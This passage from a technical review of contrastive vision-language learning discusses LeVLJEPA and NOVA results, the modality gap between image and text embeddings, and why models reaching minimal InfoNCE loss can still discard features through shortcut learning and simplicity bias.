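| VQAv2, question answering with a frozen Qwen-1.5B | 49.4% | 47.7% | 54.1% |

LeVLJEPA came last on all four zero-shot benchmarks at this scale, and on pet breeds it trailed the sigmoid loss by almost 18 points. Kuhn and colleagues regard this as expected, because zero-shot classification involves picking the best-fitting caption from several, which is what contrastive training teaches a model to do. The linear probe suggests that the images' overall embeddings are about equally good, so the weakness is in how they align with text.

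Its advantage with patch tokens held on both region-labelling benchmarks and on three question-answering benchmarks with two language models. Most of these leads are much larger than the variation between runs, but the lead on a test for hallucinated objects with Llama-1B is not (66.9% against 65.8%, with standard deviations above 2 points). That variation comes only from retraining the small connector between encoder and language model, not the encoders. A classifier trained on its features also lost slightly less accuracy on images of objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds (17.2 points against 18.1 and 18.7).

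Kuhn and colleagues go further and call zero-shot accuracy inversely related to an encoder's value for question answering, but three encoders are weak evidence for a general claim. The batch size of 4,096 was also only an eighth of CLIP's, and contrastive losses improve with larger batches. A contrastive model trained with CLIP's batch size might widen its zero-shot lead, but it is unclear whether it would close the gap on patch tokens.

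LeVLJEPA performed about equally well with batches of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. Kuhn and colleagues correctly argue that SIGReg has the same target distribution whatever the batch size, but Das and Chaudhari's result implies that small batches enforce it more loosely. This difference did not hurt accuracy within the range tested.

#### Freezing the text encoder

An earlier method from the same group, NOVA, avoids the stop-gradient by freezing most of the text side. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (Kuhn, Serra and Buettner, 2026) applies it to chest X-rays. The text encoder is a frozen ClinicalBERT, a language model already trained on clinical notes, and a trainable layer maps its output to 64 dimensions. An image encoder trained from scratch feeds a predictor, which learns to match that vector from eight different crops of the X-ray. SIGReg acts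 on the image predictions and text embeddings together.

NOVA succeeded with direct regression and SIGReg, the combination that failed in LeVLJEPA's comparison. After training on 130,291 X-rays with their reports, its area under the ROC curve (the percent chance that a diseased image ranks above a healthy one) averaged 76.3 across three test sets. With image encoders of the same size, MedCLIP, a contrastive method, reached 71.1 using the same frozen text model. OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on the same X-rays, reached 66.3 with InfoNCE and 68.2 with the sigmoid loss. NOVA's results also varied less between runs.

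A frozen text model helps prevent collapse because its outputs cannot change during training to match the image encoder's. ClinicalBERT already represents a report of pneumonia differently from a report of fluid in the lungs, and the image encoder has to learn that difference. Collapse is still possible, however, because the trainable layer on top of ClinicalBERT could map every report to the same point, and the predictor could learn to output that point. SIGReg presumably prevents this, but Kuhn, Serra and Buettner did not test NOVA without it.

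NOVA also trained on eight crops per image for 100 passes through the data, while the contrastive methods used single views and stopped after 10 passes because longer training made them worse. Some of the gain may come from the crops. NOVA used 64 dimensions and 256 pairs per batch, the same setting in which most of Das and Chaudhari's half-empty batches passed SIGReg's test. Pooling eight crops gives the test more points, but crops of one X-ray are far from independent. NOVA could use only part of its 64 dimensions and still classify five lung and heart conditions well, so its accuracy on them would not show whether it uses the full space.

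## Why do image and text embeddings stay in separate regions?

The centres of CLIP's image and text embeddings are 0.82 apart, even though CLIP is trained to bring matching pairs together, such as a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat". Liang and colleagues, who measured this gap, trace it to the untrained encoders. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, where every embedding points in nearly the same direction, and two networks with different random weights have different cones.

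The usual measure of the gap is the distance between the two centres:

$$\Delta=\Big\|\frac1N\sum_{i}x_i-\frac1N\sum_{i}y_i\Big\|$$

This distance can be zero even when partners are far apart, so Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, also report the average cosine similarity between partners, which was only 0.34 for a model they trained on COCO with CLIP's loss. Another measure is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means it cannot tell them apart, and 100% means a flat boundary separates them completely. The embeddings can be partly separable even when their centres are close. In one model that Mager and colleagues trained, the centres were only 0.12 apart, but the classifier was right 74% of the time.

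### What a gap costs

Take a batch of 32,768 pairs at CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, and suppose that all partners have a cosine similarity of 0.30 and all other image-caption combinations have 0.10. Dividing by the temperature gives 30 and 10, so each wrong caption gets $e^{-20}$ of the right caption's weight. The loss is

$$\ln\left(1+32{,}767\,e^{-20}\right)\approx 0.00007$$

A cosine similarity of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, so the embeddings of a matching image and caption are far apart. Yet bringing them together could lower the loss by at most 0.00007. The loss on real batches is much higher because some captions fit several pictures, but closing the gap would not correct the ranking errors this causes.

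A simple model gives the cost of a gap more generally. Let each image embedding be $(\delta w_i,\,h)$ and its caption's $(\delta w_i,\,-h)$, where $w_i$ is a unit vector that carries the content and $\delta^2+h^2=1$. If the $w_i$ average to zero, the centres are $2h$ apart. The similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ is

$$x_i\cdot y_j=\delta^2\,(w_i\cdot w_j)-h^2$$

The term $-h^2$ is the same for every combination, so it cancels in the softmax. The factor $\delta^2$ shrinks all differences between similarities, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau/\delta^2$. For a gap of 0.82, $\delta^2$ is 0.83, so the effect is the same as raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.012. If the temperature is trainable and above its minimum, training can cancel this effect too by lowering the temperature. Bangachev and colleagues show that the sigmoid loss can compensate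 for the same kind of offset by adjusting its scale and bias.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest explanation is that the image and text encoders already place their embeddings in separate cones before training. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, embedded 5,000 images and texts with 50 random initialisations of CLIP and confirmed that the distance between the two clusters was much larger than the spread within either. But a gap can also form when the embeddings start out together. Mager and colleagues trained two encoders on differently distorted versions of the same handwritten digits. The encoders had separate weights but identical starting values, so their embeddings overlapped at first. At a temperature of 0.01, the embeddings separated almost immediately and ended 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always identify which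 encoder had produced an embedding. At a temperature of 0.09, the distance was only 0.07.

A low temperature and mismatched pairs, meaning pairs that the model ranks wrongly, can together keep image and text embeddings apart. Liang and colleagues simulated a few image-text pairs, some of them mismatched, and found that moving the two modalities closer together raised the loss at a low temperature. The effect disappeared when they raised the temperature or removed the mismatched pairs. Grassucci and colleagues ran a similar simulation with two mismatched pairs out of six, and the InfoNCE loss was lowest when partners were about 60 degrees apart. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites an analysis of training dynamics that also identifies mismatched pairs and a learnable temperature as key contributors to the separation.

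The simple model above suggests that a gap can lower the loss by acting as a higher temperature when a model makes ranking errors and its temperature is at the floor. At a temperature of 0.01, a wrong caption that leads the right one by 0.04 in similarity causes a loss of 4.0. A gap wide enough to halve all similarity differences cuts this loss to 2.1. For an image whose right caption leads every wrong one by 0.30, the same gap raises the loss only to 0.01, even with 32,767 wrong captions.

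Mager and colleagues make the related argument that, at low temperatures, errors add less to the loss when all similarities shrink towards their mean. This explains why the similarities crowd together but not why the modalities separate, since the similarities would be just as crowded if both modalities formed tight clusters in the same place. Moving all images away from all captions doesn't lower the InfoNCE loss if every image-caption similarity falls by the same amount, because the numerator and denominator then shrink by the same factor.

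It is unclear why training ends with two clusters rather than one. In simulations by Chowers and colleagues, embeddings that began without a gap never developed one, whatever the temperature. The simulated points could move freely and match perfectly, whereas Mager and colleagues' encoders had to match digits under random distortion. This difference is consistent with ranking errors playing a role, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

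#### Captions that say less than images

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to images containing more information than their captions. For example, the caption "a dog on a sofa" fits many different photographs. To test this explanation, Chowers and colleagues analyse two images with the same caption and argue that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. However, the loss in their example depends only on the difference between the caption's distances to the two images. It is equally low wherever the caption is equally far from both, so a shared caption creates no pressure to narrow or widen the gap.

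The digit experiment is better evidence that a gap can form without one encoder receiving less information than the other. Both encoders received equally distorted versions of the same images, so neither had less information, and a gap still formed. Vague captions may still widen the gap by causing ranking errors.

#### Dimensional collapse

*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* attributes the gap to dimensional collapse. It proves that, with unlimited data and a fixed temperature, a cone of image embeddings and a cone of text embeddings should end up with the same centre, whatever their size. But if the image and text embeddings are confined to two different hyperplanes, the angle between their centres converges to the smallest angle the hyperplanes allow.

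Chowers and colleagues dispute that collapse causes the gap. In one of their simulations, the embeddings began with equal variance in every direction and ended with a gap. In another, each modality began on a single line, and training ended with perfect alignment. These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies only to embeddings that stay within their hyperplanes, because the simulated points were free to leave. But the results do show that collapse at the start is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. Their own explanation still involves the loss of one dimension during training.

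### How training can preserve a gap

Chowers and colleagues prove two theorems about embeddings that start in two tight, well-separated clusters. Let $Q(k,i)$ be the softmax share of caption $i$ among all captions for image $k$, and let $S_i=\sum_k Q(k,i)$ be the caption's total share over all images. The average of $S_i$ is 1. With $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ for the two centres, the early movement of caption $i$ is approximately

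$$\dot y_i\propto(1-S_i)(\mu_x-\mu_y),\qquad S_i\approx1+\frac{2}{\tau}(\mu_x-\mu_y)\cdot(y_i-\mu_y)$$

A caption slightly nearer to the image cluster than the other captions is nearer to every image in it, so its share $S_i$ rises above 1. Repulsion then outweighs attraction, and the caption moves away from the images. A caption farther away than average has $S_i$ below 1 and moves toward them. If the clusters are 1 apart and the temperature is 0.1, a difference of 0.01 in distance is enough to change $S_i$ to 1.2 for the nearer caption or 0.8 for the farther one. The same happens to the images. Each cluster flattens into a layer perpendicular to the line between the centres, so training first removes the variance along the gap.

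The second theorem describes what happens next if all images have the same coordinate $a$ along the gap and all captions have the same coordinate $b$. A caption's own image attracts it along this direction with strength $a-b$, while all the images together repel it. If every $S_i$ equals 1, the repulsion weights sum to 1, so the combined repulsion is $-(a-b)$ and cancels the attraction. Gradient descent then keeps aligning images with their captions in every other direction but no longer changes the gap.

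Every $S_i$ equals 1 when each image's clear best match is its own caption and no caption attracts extra images. In the simulations, this was false early in training and approximately true later. In one simulation, two clusters with a spread of 0.01 started at opposite ends of a line of length 1, at a temperature of 0.1. After ten million steps, the loss was almost zero, but a gap remained.

The cancellation is exact only for points that move freely in flat space. On a sphere, closing the gap also widens the range of similarities, as in the simple model, so some pressure to close it remains as long as the loss is above zero. This may be why the gap closed when Chowers and colleagues trained at temperatures of 1 or more. The theorems also cover only the embeddings, not the network weights that produce them. They explain how a gap can survive training, but not how one formed between Mager and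 colleagues' identical encoders.

### When separation is unavoidable

Under the sigmoid loss, some solutions with zero loss must have a gap between image and text embeddings. In September 2025, Bangachev and colleagues proved this for $N$ pairs in $d$ dimensions, with $N\ge d+2$. If every matched pair has a positive inner product and every mismatched pair a negative one, some hyperplane through the origin has all the images on one side and at least $N-d$ of the captions on the other. With 10 billion pairs and 1,000 dimensions, all but at most 1,000 captions would be on the opposite side from the images.

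The proof shows that some direction $h$ has a positive inner product with every image and is a positive combination of at most $d$ images. Any caption that does not belong to one of those images has a negative inner product with each of them, and therefore with $h$.

The number $d+2$ matters because at most $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can all be at obtuse angles to one another. In a plane, three image-caption pairs can sit 120 degrees apart with each caption exactly on its image, so matched pairs have inner product 1 and mismatched pairs −0.5. With a fourth pair, mismatched inner products can all stay negative only if images and their captions separate.

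*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* proves that perfect alignment is optimal for two encoders when the temperature is fixed and the number of pairs goes to infinity. At that optimum, matching image and text embeddings coincide and the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, so about half of the mismatched pairs have positive inner products. The separation theorem does not apply to such an arrangement, so the two results are consistent.

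Bangachev and colleagues assume a trainable scale and bias. Under that assumption, a finite arrangement of embeddings can reach zero loss whenever every matched pair is more similar than every mismatched pair, whether or not there is a gap between images and texts. The theorem guarantees a gap only when zero can serve as the boundary between matched and mismatched similarities. It neither guarantees nor rules out a gap in the example with similarities of 0.30 and 0.10, since both are above zero.

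Trained SigLIP models only partly meet the theorem's conditions. Bangachev and colleagues tested eight of them on ImageNet, and in each one a hyperplane separated images from texts without error. Each model's average inner product for mismatched pairs was slightly negative, between −0.04 and −0.002. But the top 5% of mismatched pairs had positive inner products in every model, so the theorem's premise was false for many pairs. The theorem therefore makes the observed separation less surprising but does not strictly explain it.

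### Does the gap do harm?

*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap between image and text embeddings has no consistent effect across tasks. The effect depends on how the embeddings are changed and then used.

Ranking captions for a photograph should be the use least sensitive to the gap between image and text embeddings, because shifting all captions equally, at right angles to the differences between them, doesn't change their order. In practice, the vector between the centres of the image and text embeddings is only nearly at right angles to these differences, so moving the captions along it favours some over others. Chowers and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was best when they widened the gap slightly, but retrieval on COCO was best with the gap unchanged.

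#### Robustness to noise

Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that an embedding's nearest neighbour stays the same after random noise is added to the candidates. When a model chooses between the captions "dog" and "frog" for a photograph, the boundary is a hyperplane halfway between the two captions. Noise in the captions tilts this boundary, which shifts it more at points farther from the captions. The standard deviation of the shift at the photograph is proportional to the photograph's distance from the captions' centre, so a wider gap between image and text embeddings makes the photograph more likely to change class.

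Their remedy needs no training. It computes the vector between the centres of the image and caption embeddings, removes the parts that lie along directions in which the captions vary, and shifts all captions by the remainder. If the remainder is too short to make much difference, the method leaves in the parts along directions with little variance, which closes more of the gap but may change some rankings. On ImageNet and COCO, this raised robustness by up to about 10% and lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

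A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer also scores well on robustness in this sense, but Chowers and colleagues measured accuracy directly too. They took multiple-choice questions about pictures, replaced each correct answer with another acceptable wording, and drew new wrong answers at random from other questions. Accuracy on the altered questions rose as the gap closed, and accuracy on the original questions did not change. The improvement is encouraging because the theory assumes independent noise, whereas rewording captions shifts their embeddings in a strongly correlated way.

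#### Grouping by meaning

The gap matters more when images and texts have to be grouped together. A clustering algorithm will put photographs of cats and sentences about cats in the same cluster only if they are close in absolute terms. In the simple model, each embedding is half the gap away from the midpoint of its pair. A gap of 0.82 therefore adds $0.41^2\approx0.17$ to the average squared distance from a group's centre, whatever the group is about.

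To test whether the gap between modalities harms clustering, Grassucci and colleagues shifted a trained model's embeddings on MSR-VTT, a set of captioned videos with sound. They measured clustering with V-measure, which scores how well clusters agree with known categories, from 0 to 100. Closing the gap raised V-measure by 17.5 points and hardly changed retrieval. Since they changed only the positions of existing embeddings, this is fairly direct evidence that the gap harms clustering.

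They also trained models with two terms added to InfoNCE. One is the squared distance between partners. The other spreads out the midpoints of the pairs, which prevents collapse without pulling partners apart. On COCO they compared this with CLIP's learnable temperature and with a fixed temperature:

| Training on COCO | Distance between centres | V-measure | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Retrieval, right item first |
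|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learnable temperature | 0.47 | 12.98 | 26.3% | 74.6% |
| InfoNCE, fixed temperature | 0.12 | 12.99 | 31.0% | 73.2% |
| InfoNCE with both added terms | 0.03 | 23.63 | 36.4% | 70.3% |

The added terms nearly doubled V-measure but lowered retrieval by 4.3 points, which seems to conflict with Grassucci and colleagues' claim that their method does not compromise retrieval. The middle row also casts doubt on their explanation, because fixing the temperature removed about three quarters of the gap but left V-measure unchanged. The added terms may have improved the clusters in some way other than by reducing the gap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, reducing the gap from 0.86 to 0.09 raised V-measure by only 0.9 points.

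The clearest harm is in searches of mixed collections. When Grassucci and colleagues searched COCO's images and captions together, the ordinary model's nearest results always had the same modality as the query, so a text query returned only texts. With the added terms, the results included both images and texts. Models that combine the embeddings with further trained networks also did better. A network that scores image-text matches ranked the right item first in 77.3% of cases, up from 72.5%, and a caption generator's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, rose from 153.2 to 160.9.

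### Closing the gap during training

Mager and colleagues' method, xNCE, adds two kinds of comparison that InfoNCE lacks: images with images and texts with texts. It swaps the image and the caption in a small share of pairs before computing the table of similarities. If 1% of pairs are swapped, about 2% of the negatives compare two images or two texts. Moving images away from texts then no longer lowers all the negative similarities, because the images stay close to one another.

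They included xNCE in their COCO comparison of low and high temperatures, along with a version of InfoNCE that has the extra alignment and uniformity terms that Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe proposed:

| Method | Distance between centres | Modality classifier | COCO retrieval, right caption first | ImageNet zero-shot | Object probe (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, temperature from 0.01 | 0.88 | 100% | 75.8% | 51.9% | 18.2 |
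| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 50% | 49.7% | 15.5% | 70.5 |
| InfoNCE with extra terms | 0.12 | 80% | 76.3% | 43.6% | 60.0 |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 74% | 75.8% | 54.0% | 17.9 |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 54% | 75.2% | 46.3% | 28.9 |

Raising the temperature closes the gap the most but ruins retrieval and zero-shot classification. The extra terms preserve retrieval but lower the ImageNet score by 8 points and lengthen training by 25 to 30%. Swapping 1% of pairs removes most of the gap with almost no measured harm and improves zero-shot accuracy by 2 points, but swapping half of them loses that advantage.

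The two models with a distance of 0.12 differ by more than 40 points on the object probe. Swapping 1% of pairs closed most of the gap between image and text embeddings without improving the probe score, so the gap was probably not what kept the score low. Some of the gain in zero-shot accuracy could come from temperature alone, because Mager and colleagues tried several starting temperatures for xNCE and chose 0.02, but started the low-temperature InfoNCE model at 0.01.

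#### Changing the shape of the space

In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) leave the original encoders frozen and train a small shared network on top. A softmax turns the network's output into non-negative numbers that sum to one. The distance between two outputs is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Both modalities then have to divide the same fixed total among the same coordinates, so they can no longer lie on opposite sides of a sphere.

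Gupta and colleagues report that this reduces the distance between the image and text centres by 97 to 99% compared with the frozen encoders. But distances between probability vectors are often much smaller than distances on a unit sphere, where two random points in many dimensions are about 1.41 apart. They therefore also divide the distance between centres by the typical spread within each modality.

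With a linear layer on COCO, adding the softmax reduced the distance between the centres from 0.647 to 0.021. Relative to the spread, however, the gap fell only from 0.73 to 0.48. Retrieval also became slightly worse. On a ranking scale from 0 to 1, the score for finding images from text fell from 0.711 to 0.691, and the score for finding text from images fell from 0.644 to 0.593. Both were still better than the frozen encoder's scores of 0.630 and 0.529.

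## Why can a model reach the lowest loss and still discard features?

Closing the gap between image and text embeddings doesn't determine which facts about a picture the embeddings record, and the InfoNCE loss also leaves this largely open. Picking one partner out of CLIP's batch of 32,768 takes only 15 bits of information, because $2^{15}=32{,}768$. If an image and its caption both yield the same short code, the encoders can match them using that code and ignore everything else.

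Fifteen bits are enough only if every pair in the batch gets a different code. The encoders cannot arrange this, because each processes one picture or one caption at a time. Suppose instead that the codes are random. Some pairs then share a code by accident, and the model has to guess between them:

| Code length | Accidental rivals per item | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 20 bits | 0.03 | 0.02 |
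| 25 bits | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

A 512-entry embedding can easily hold a 25-bit code if 25 entries are set to 0.2 or −0.2 according to the code and the other 487 are zero. The vector then has length one, and two codes that differ in a single bit have a cosine similarity of 0.92. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a code with one wrong bit gets $e^{-8}$ times the weight of the right code, so it adds almost nothing to the loss.

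Real features are less efficient than random bits for telling pairs apart. If 5% of pictures contain a dog, two random pictures match on this feature 90.5% of the time, so it provides only 0.14 bits for distinguishing them. Matching a 25-bit code would take about 174 such independent features. Ordinary captions also contain no ready-made code, and words such as "dog" and "sofa" may be the easiest thing to match. The bit count therefore shows that a model could ignore most of a picture with almost no increase in loss, but not that it will.

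### What the loss can certify

The same 15 bits limit how much mutual information between images and captions InfoNCE can certify. The lower bound that training maximises is

$$I(\text{image};\text{caption})\;\ge\;\ln N-L_{\text{InfoNCE}}$$

The loss cannot be negative, so the bound never exceeds $\ln N$, which is 10.397 nats, or 15 bits, for CLIP's batch size. The random 25-bit code already brings the bound within 0.0007 nats of this maximum. Encoders that recorded far more of each picture could raise the bound by at most that amount, however much information the images and captions share.

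Even if the ceiling were higher, more mutual information would not guarantee a better representation. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, cut images of handwritten digits in half and trained one encoder on the top halves and another on the bottom halves. They used invertible networks, whose input can always be reconstructed from their output, so the true mutual information stayed constant throughout training. Yet the InfoNCE estimate rose, and so did the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicted the digit from the top half's embedding.

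Tschannen and colleagues then trained another invertible encoder to make the linear classifier's job as hard as possible. The classifier's accuracy fell below the 85% that a linear classifier reaches on raw pixels, although the encoder still preserved all the information in the image. They compare this with saving an image as a PNG, which also loses no information but produces bits that a linear classifier can hardly use.

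Those encoders kept the features in an unreadable form. Another of their experiments comes closer to showing actual loss of information. They started with invertible networks that could become non-invertible during training, and added the same random noise to both halves, so that discarding any of it would lower the true mutual information. Training still made the encoder steadily harder to invert. The ceiling plausibly explains this, because the bound cannot exceed 7 bits with batches of 128, so training has little incentive to preserve hundreds of noise values.

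### Many encoders reach the same optimum

The bit count is about encoders that come close to the lowest loss. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that some encoders reach the lowest loss exactly and still discard a feature.

The setting is image-only training with a single encoder, in the limit of infinitely many negatives. Each image is generated from several independent features, and each feature is a random point on a sphere with the same dimension as the embedding sphere. Different feature values always produce different images, and distorting an image never makes it identical to a distorted version of another. The encoder can be any measurable function, including very irregular ones. An encoder *suppresses* a feature if the embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. It *distinguishes* a feature if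 different values always lead to sets of embeddings that don't overlap.

Proposition 1 holds that, for every feature, one optimal encoder suppresses it and another distinguishes it. Pictures of a coloured clock hand make the proof concrete. Let the hue be an angle $h$ on the colour wheel and the hand's direction an angle $d$, both random, and let the embedding be a point on a circle. Consider three encoders:

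- One outputs $h$ and ignores the direction.
- One outputs $d$ and ignores the hue.
- One outputs the sum $h+d$, wrapped around the circle.

Two versions of the same picture share both angles, so each encoder gives them identical embeddings, and alignment is perfect. Each encoder also spreads its embeddings evenly around the circle, so uniformity is perfect. All three therefore reach the minimum that Wang and Isola derived. Robinson and colleagues don't discuss the sum, but this case follows from their definitions. For any fixed hue, the random direction spreads $h+d$ evenly around the circle, so the hue can't be inferred from the embedding. The same is true of the direction, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still be useless to someone who wants either feature.

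The result assumes that a single feature can fill the whole embedding space. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and no single feature of a photograph covers a sphere of that size evenly. The bit count is a better guide for CLIP because it allows a code to use few dimensions, with a small increase in loss instead of none.

#### Negatives that share a feature

Proposition 2 shows how the choice of negatives can make an optimal encoder suppress a feature. Suppose every batch contains clock hands of a single hue, red in one batch and blue in the next. Hue cannot separate the pictures within a batch, so an encoder that outputs only the hue $h$ gives them all the same embedding. The loss on red batches is lowest when the embeddings of red pictures are spread evenly around the whole circle, and the same is true for blue. An optimal encoder therefore gives red and blue pictures the same distribution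 of embeddings, which is what it means to suppress hue.

Robinson and colleagues prove this for any set of features that an image always shares with its negatives, under the same assumptions as before. This suggests that building batches from similar pictures to make matching harder may make the model discard the feature that makes them similar. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) makes a related claim about models that match sounds to text, that the composition of a batch determines which attribute they learn as well as how quickly they learn.

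### Lower loss with higher error

Robinson and colleagues used two artificial datasets to test whether lower loss can accompany worse features. Trifeature contains 100,000 images, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. STL-digits places copies of a handwritten digit over a photograph from STL10, which has ten object classes. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits, varying the temperature or the emphasis on hard negatives, then fitted linear classifiers to predict each feature from the encoders' outputs.

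Encoders with lower InfoNCE loss made fewer errors on colour and digits but more on shape, texture and the objects in the photographs. Someone who chose the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to get one that recognises objects poorly.

This doesn't mean that training one encoder for longer would have made its object recognition worse. Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to make the encoders comparable, but they had trained some of them at other temperatures or with harder negatives. Those encoders may have a higher loss simply because they were trained for a different version of the task. The STL-digits correlations are also less secure than those for Trifeature because they come from only seven encoders.

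The training settings affected which features the encoders represented. The Trifeature encoders represented colour well and shape and texture badly when trained with a high temperature and easy negatives, and this reversed with a low temperature or hard negatives. On STL-digits, the objects were harder to read from an encoder trained with the easiest settings than from the same network with random weights, so training had removed usable information.

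Lowering the temperature shifts weight towards the negatives that the encoder finds most similar to the picture in question. Suppose an encoder relies on colour, so that two pictures have a similarity of 0.9 if they share a colour and 0.1 if they don't, and one negative in ten has the same colour as the picture in question. The same-coloured negatives receive 35% of the total weight among negatives at a temperature of 0.5, and 99.7% at 0.1. At the lower temperature, nearly all the repulsion acts between pictures that colour cannot separate, which forces the encoder to use shape or texture.

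A low temperature can therefore help when the easy feature leaves many pictures hard to tell apart. If the easy feature already identifies every partner, as a 25-bit code does, no confusions remain, and changing the temperature cannot create any. Robinson and colleagues' remedy, implicit feature modification, shifts the embeddings during training so that the features in use become less effective at separating pairs.

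Colour was also easier to use in this experiment than it normally would be, because Robinson and colleagues turned off SimCLR's usual colour changes for Trifeature.

### Why training picks the easy feature

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, argue that the loss leaves several solutions open and that gradient descent favours the simplest. They measure simplicity by the size of the weights. In their model, an image is a sum of features at right angles to each other, plus noise. A picture might combine an animal (dog or cat), its coat (fluffy or not) and a background (grass or forest), each with its own strength. The encoder is linear, and the loss is a relative of InfoNCE called the spectral contrastive loss:

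$$L=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big]$$

where $x^+$ is another version of $x$ and $x^-$ is an independent image.

An example with two features, no noise and a single output number shows how an encoder can discard a feature at the lowest loss. The background is $\pm2$ and the coat is $\pm1$, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the average squared output is $q=(2w_1)^2+w_2^2$. The loss is $-2q+q^2$, which reaches its minimum of −1 whenever $q=1$. The encoder can reach this minimum with the background alone, the coat alone or any mixture that gives $q=1$. Using the background alone takes a weight of ½, while using the coat alone takes a weight of 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights therefore keeps the background and discards the coat, because the background is stronger in the input.

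With a second output number, an encoder can keep both features and the minimum loss drops to −2, so keeping the coat now lowers the loss. Xue and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest-weight solution suppresses features when the embedding has too few dimensions. Even with enough dimensions, it can suppress features if the distortions that produce positive pairs preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. They recommend larger embeddings and better distortions.

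The advice about dimensions may help CLIP less. Each additional feature lowers the spectral loss in this example by the same amount, but with InfoNCE at a low temperature, the benefit shrinks towards zero once the existing features separate the batch. The point about distortions applies more readily to CLIP, because captions also preserve some features poorly. For example, they seldom mention a coat.

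The proofs also describe the smallest-weight solution, not the path of training. For what happens during training, Xue and colleagues rely on other work on gradient descent's preference for simple solutions and on their own experiments. One experiment used a supervised version of the loss, in which all images of the same class are positives. After 45 passes through the data, the embeddings separated both the classes and their subclasses. Later the subclasses merged, so the encoder lost a feature it had already learned.

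#### Evidence from supervised networks

Networks trained with supervision show the same preference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020), who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Every network they trained used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle did not change the predictions, and larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not fix this reliance on the digit.

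LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how this can happen in a two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ, so neither predicts the label alone. A third input agrees with the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples. It is a shortcut because the network can use it without combining it with other inputs.

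At first the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples contribute little gradient, and the weights that would combine the other two inputs stay small. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even when the network has enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

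The theorem requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, so exceptions to the shortcut must become very rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule without forgetting the shortcut.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that specifies both a rule and the labels that the rule fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.10 bits of uncertainty per example, while a better rule takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.05. The shortcut gives the shorter message up to 198,000 examples, and the better rule does after that. If the shortcut made no errors, it would give the shorter message no matter how much data there was. More web data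 should therefore help only against cues that sometimes fail.

None of these three studies trained a contrastive model, but InfoNCE has a close counterpart to this mechanism, in which the gradient for a pair vanishes as the true partner's share approaches 1. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) gives a contrastive example with sound and video. When a clip contains two sound sources, the one that starts with the higher similarity to its place in the picture dominates training, and the gradients for the other nearly vanish. The paper's method includes a masking step that strengthens this effect, so the effect should be weaker in ordinary contrastive training.

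Which features are easy to learn depends on the network as well as the data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that a stronger simplicity bias made CLIP models more sensitive to low-frequency features, meaning broad patches of brightness and colour rather than fine detail. Colour also had an advantage in Robinson and colleagues' experiment, because a linear classifier could already read it well from an untrained encoder.

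### Several captions for one image

People describe the same picture differently, so captions raise a difficulty that two crops of a photograph do not. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph with the captions "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". Both mention the boats and the car, but only the first mentions the car's colour and only the second mentions the street.

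They call an image representation *sufficient* for a caption if it keeps all the information that the image and the caption share. A sufficient representation is *minimally sufficient* if it keeps as little else about the image as possible, and *task-optimal* if it is sufficient for every caption of that image. According to their theorem, contrastive training produces minimally sufficient representations, which are never task-optimal when captions differ in this way.

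To illustrate the proof with invented amounts, suppose the boats and the car account for 6 bits of information, the colour for 2 and the street for 3. A task-optimal representation holds all 11 bits. A minimally sufficient one holds 8 for the caption about the red car, or 9 for the caption about the street. A minimally sufficient representation holds less than a task-optimal one whenever each caption contains information the other lacks.

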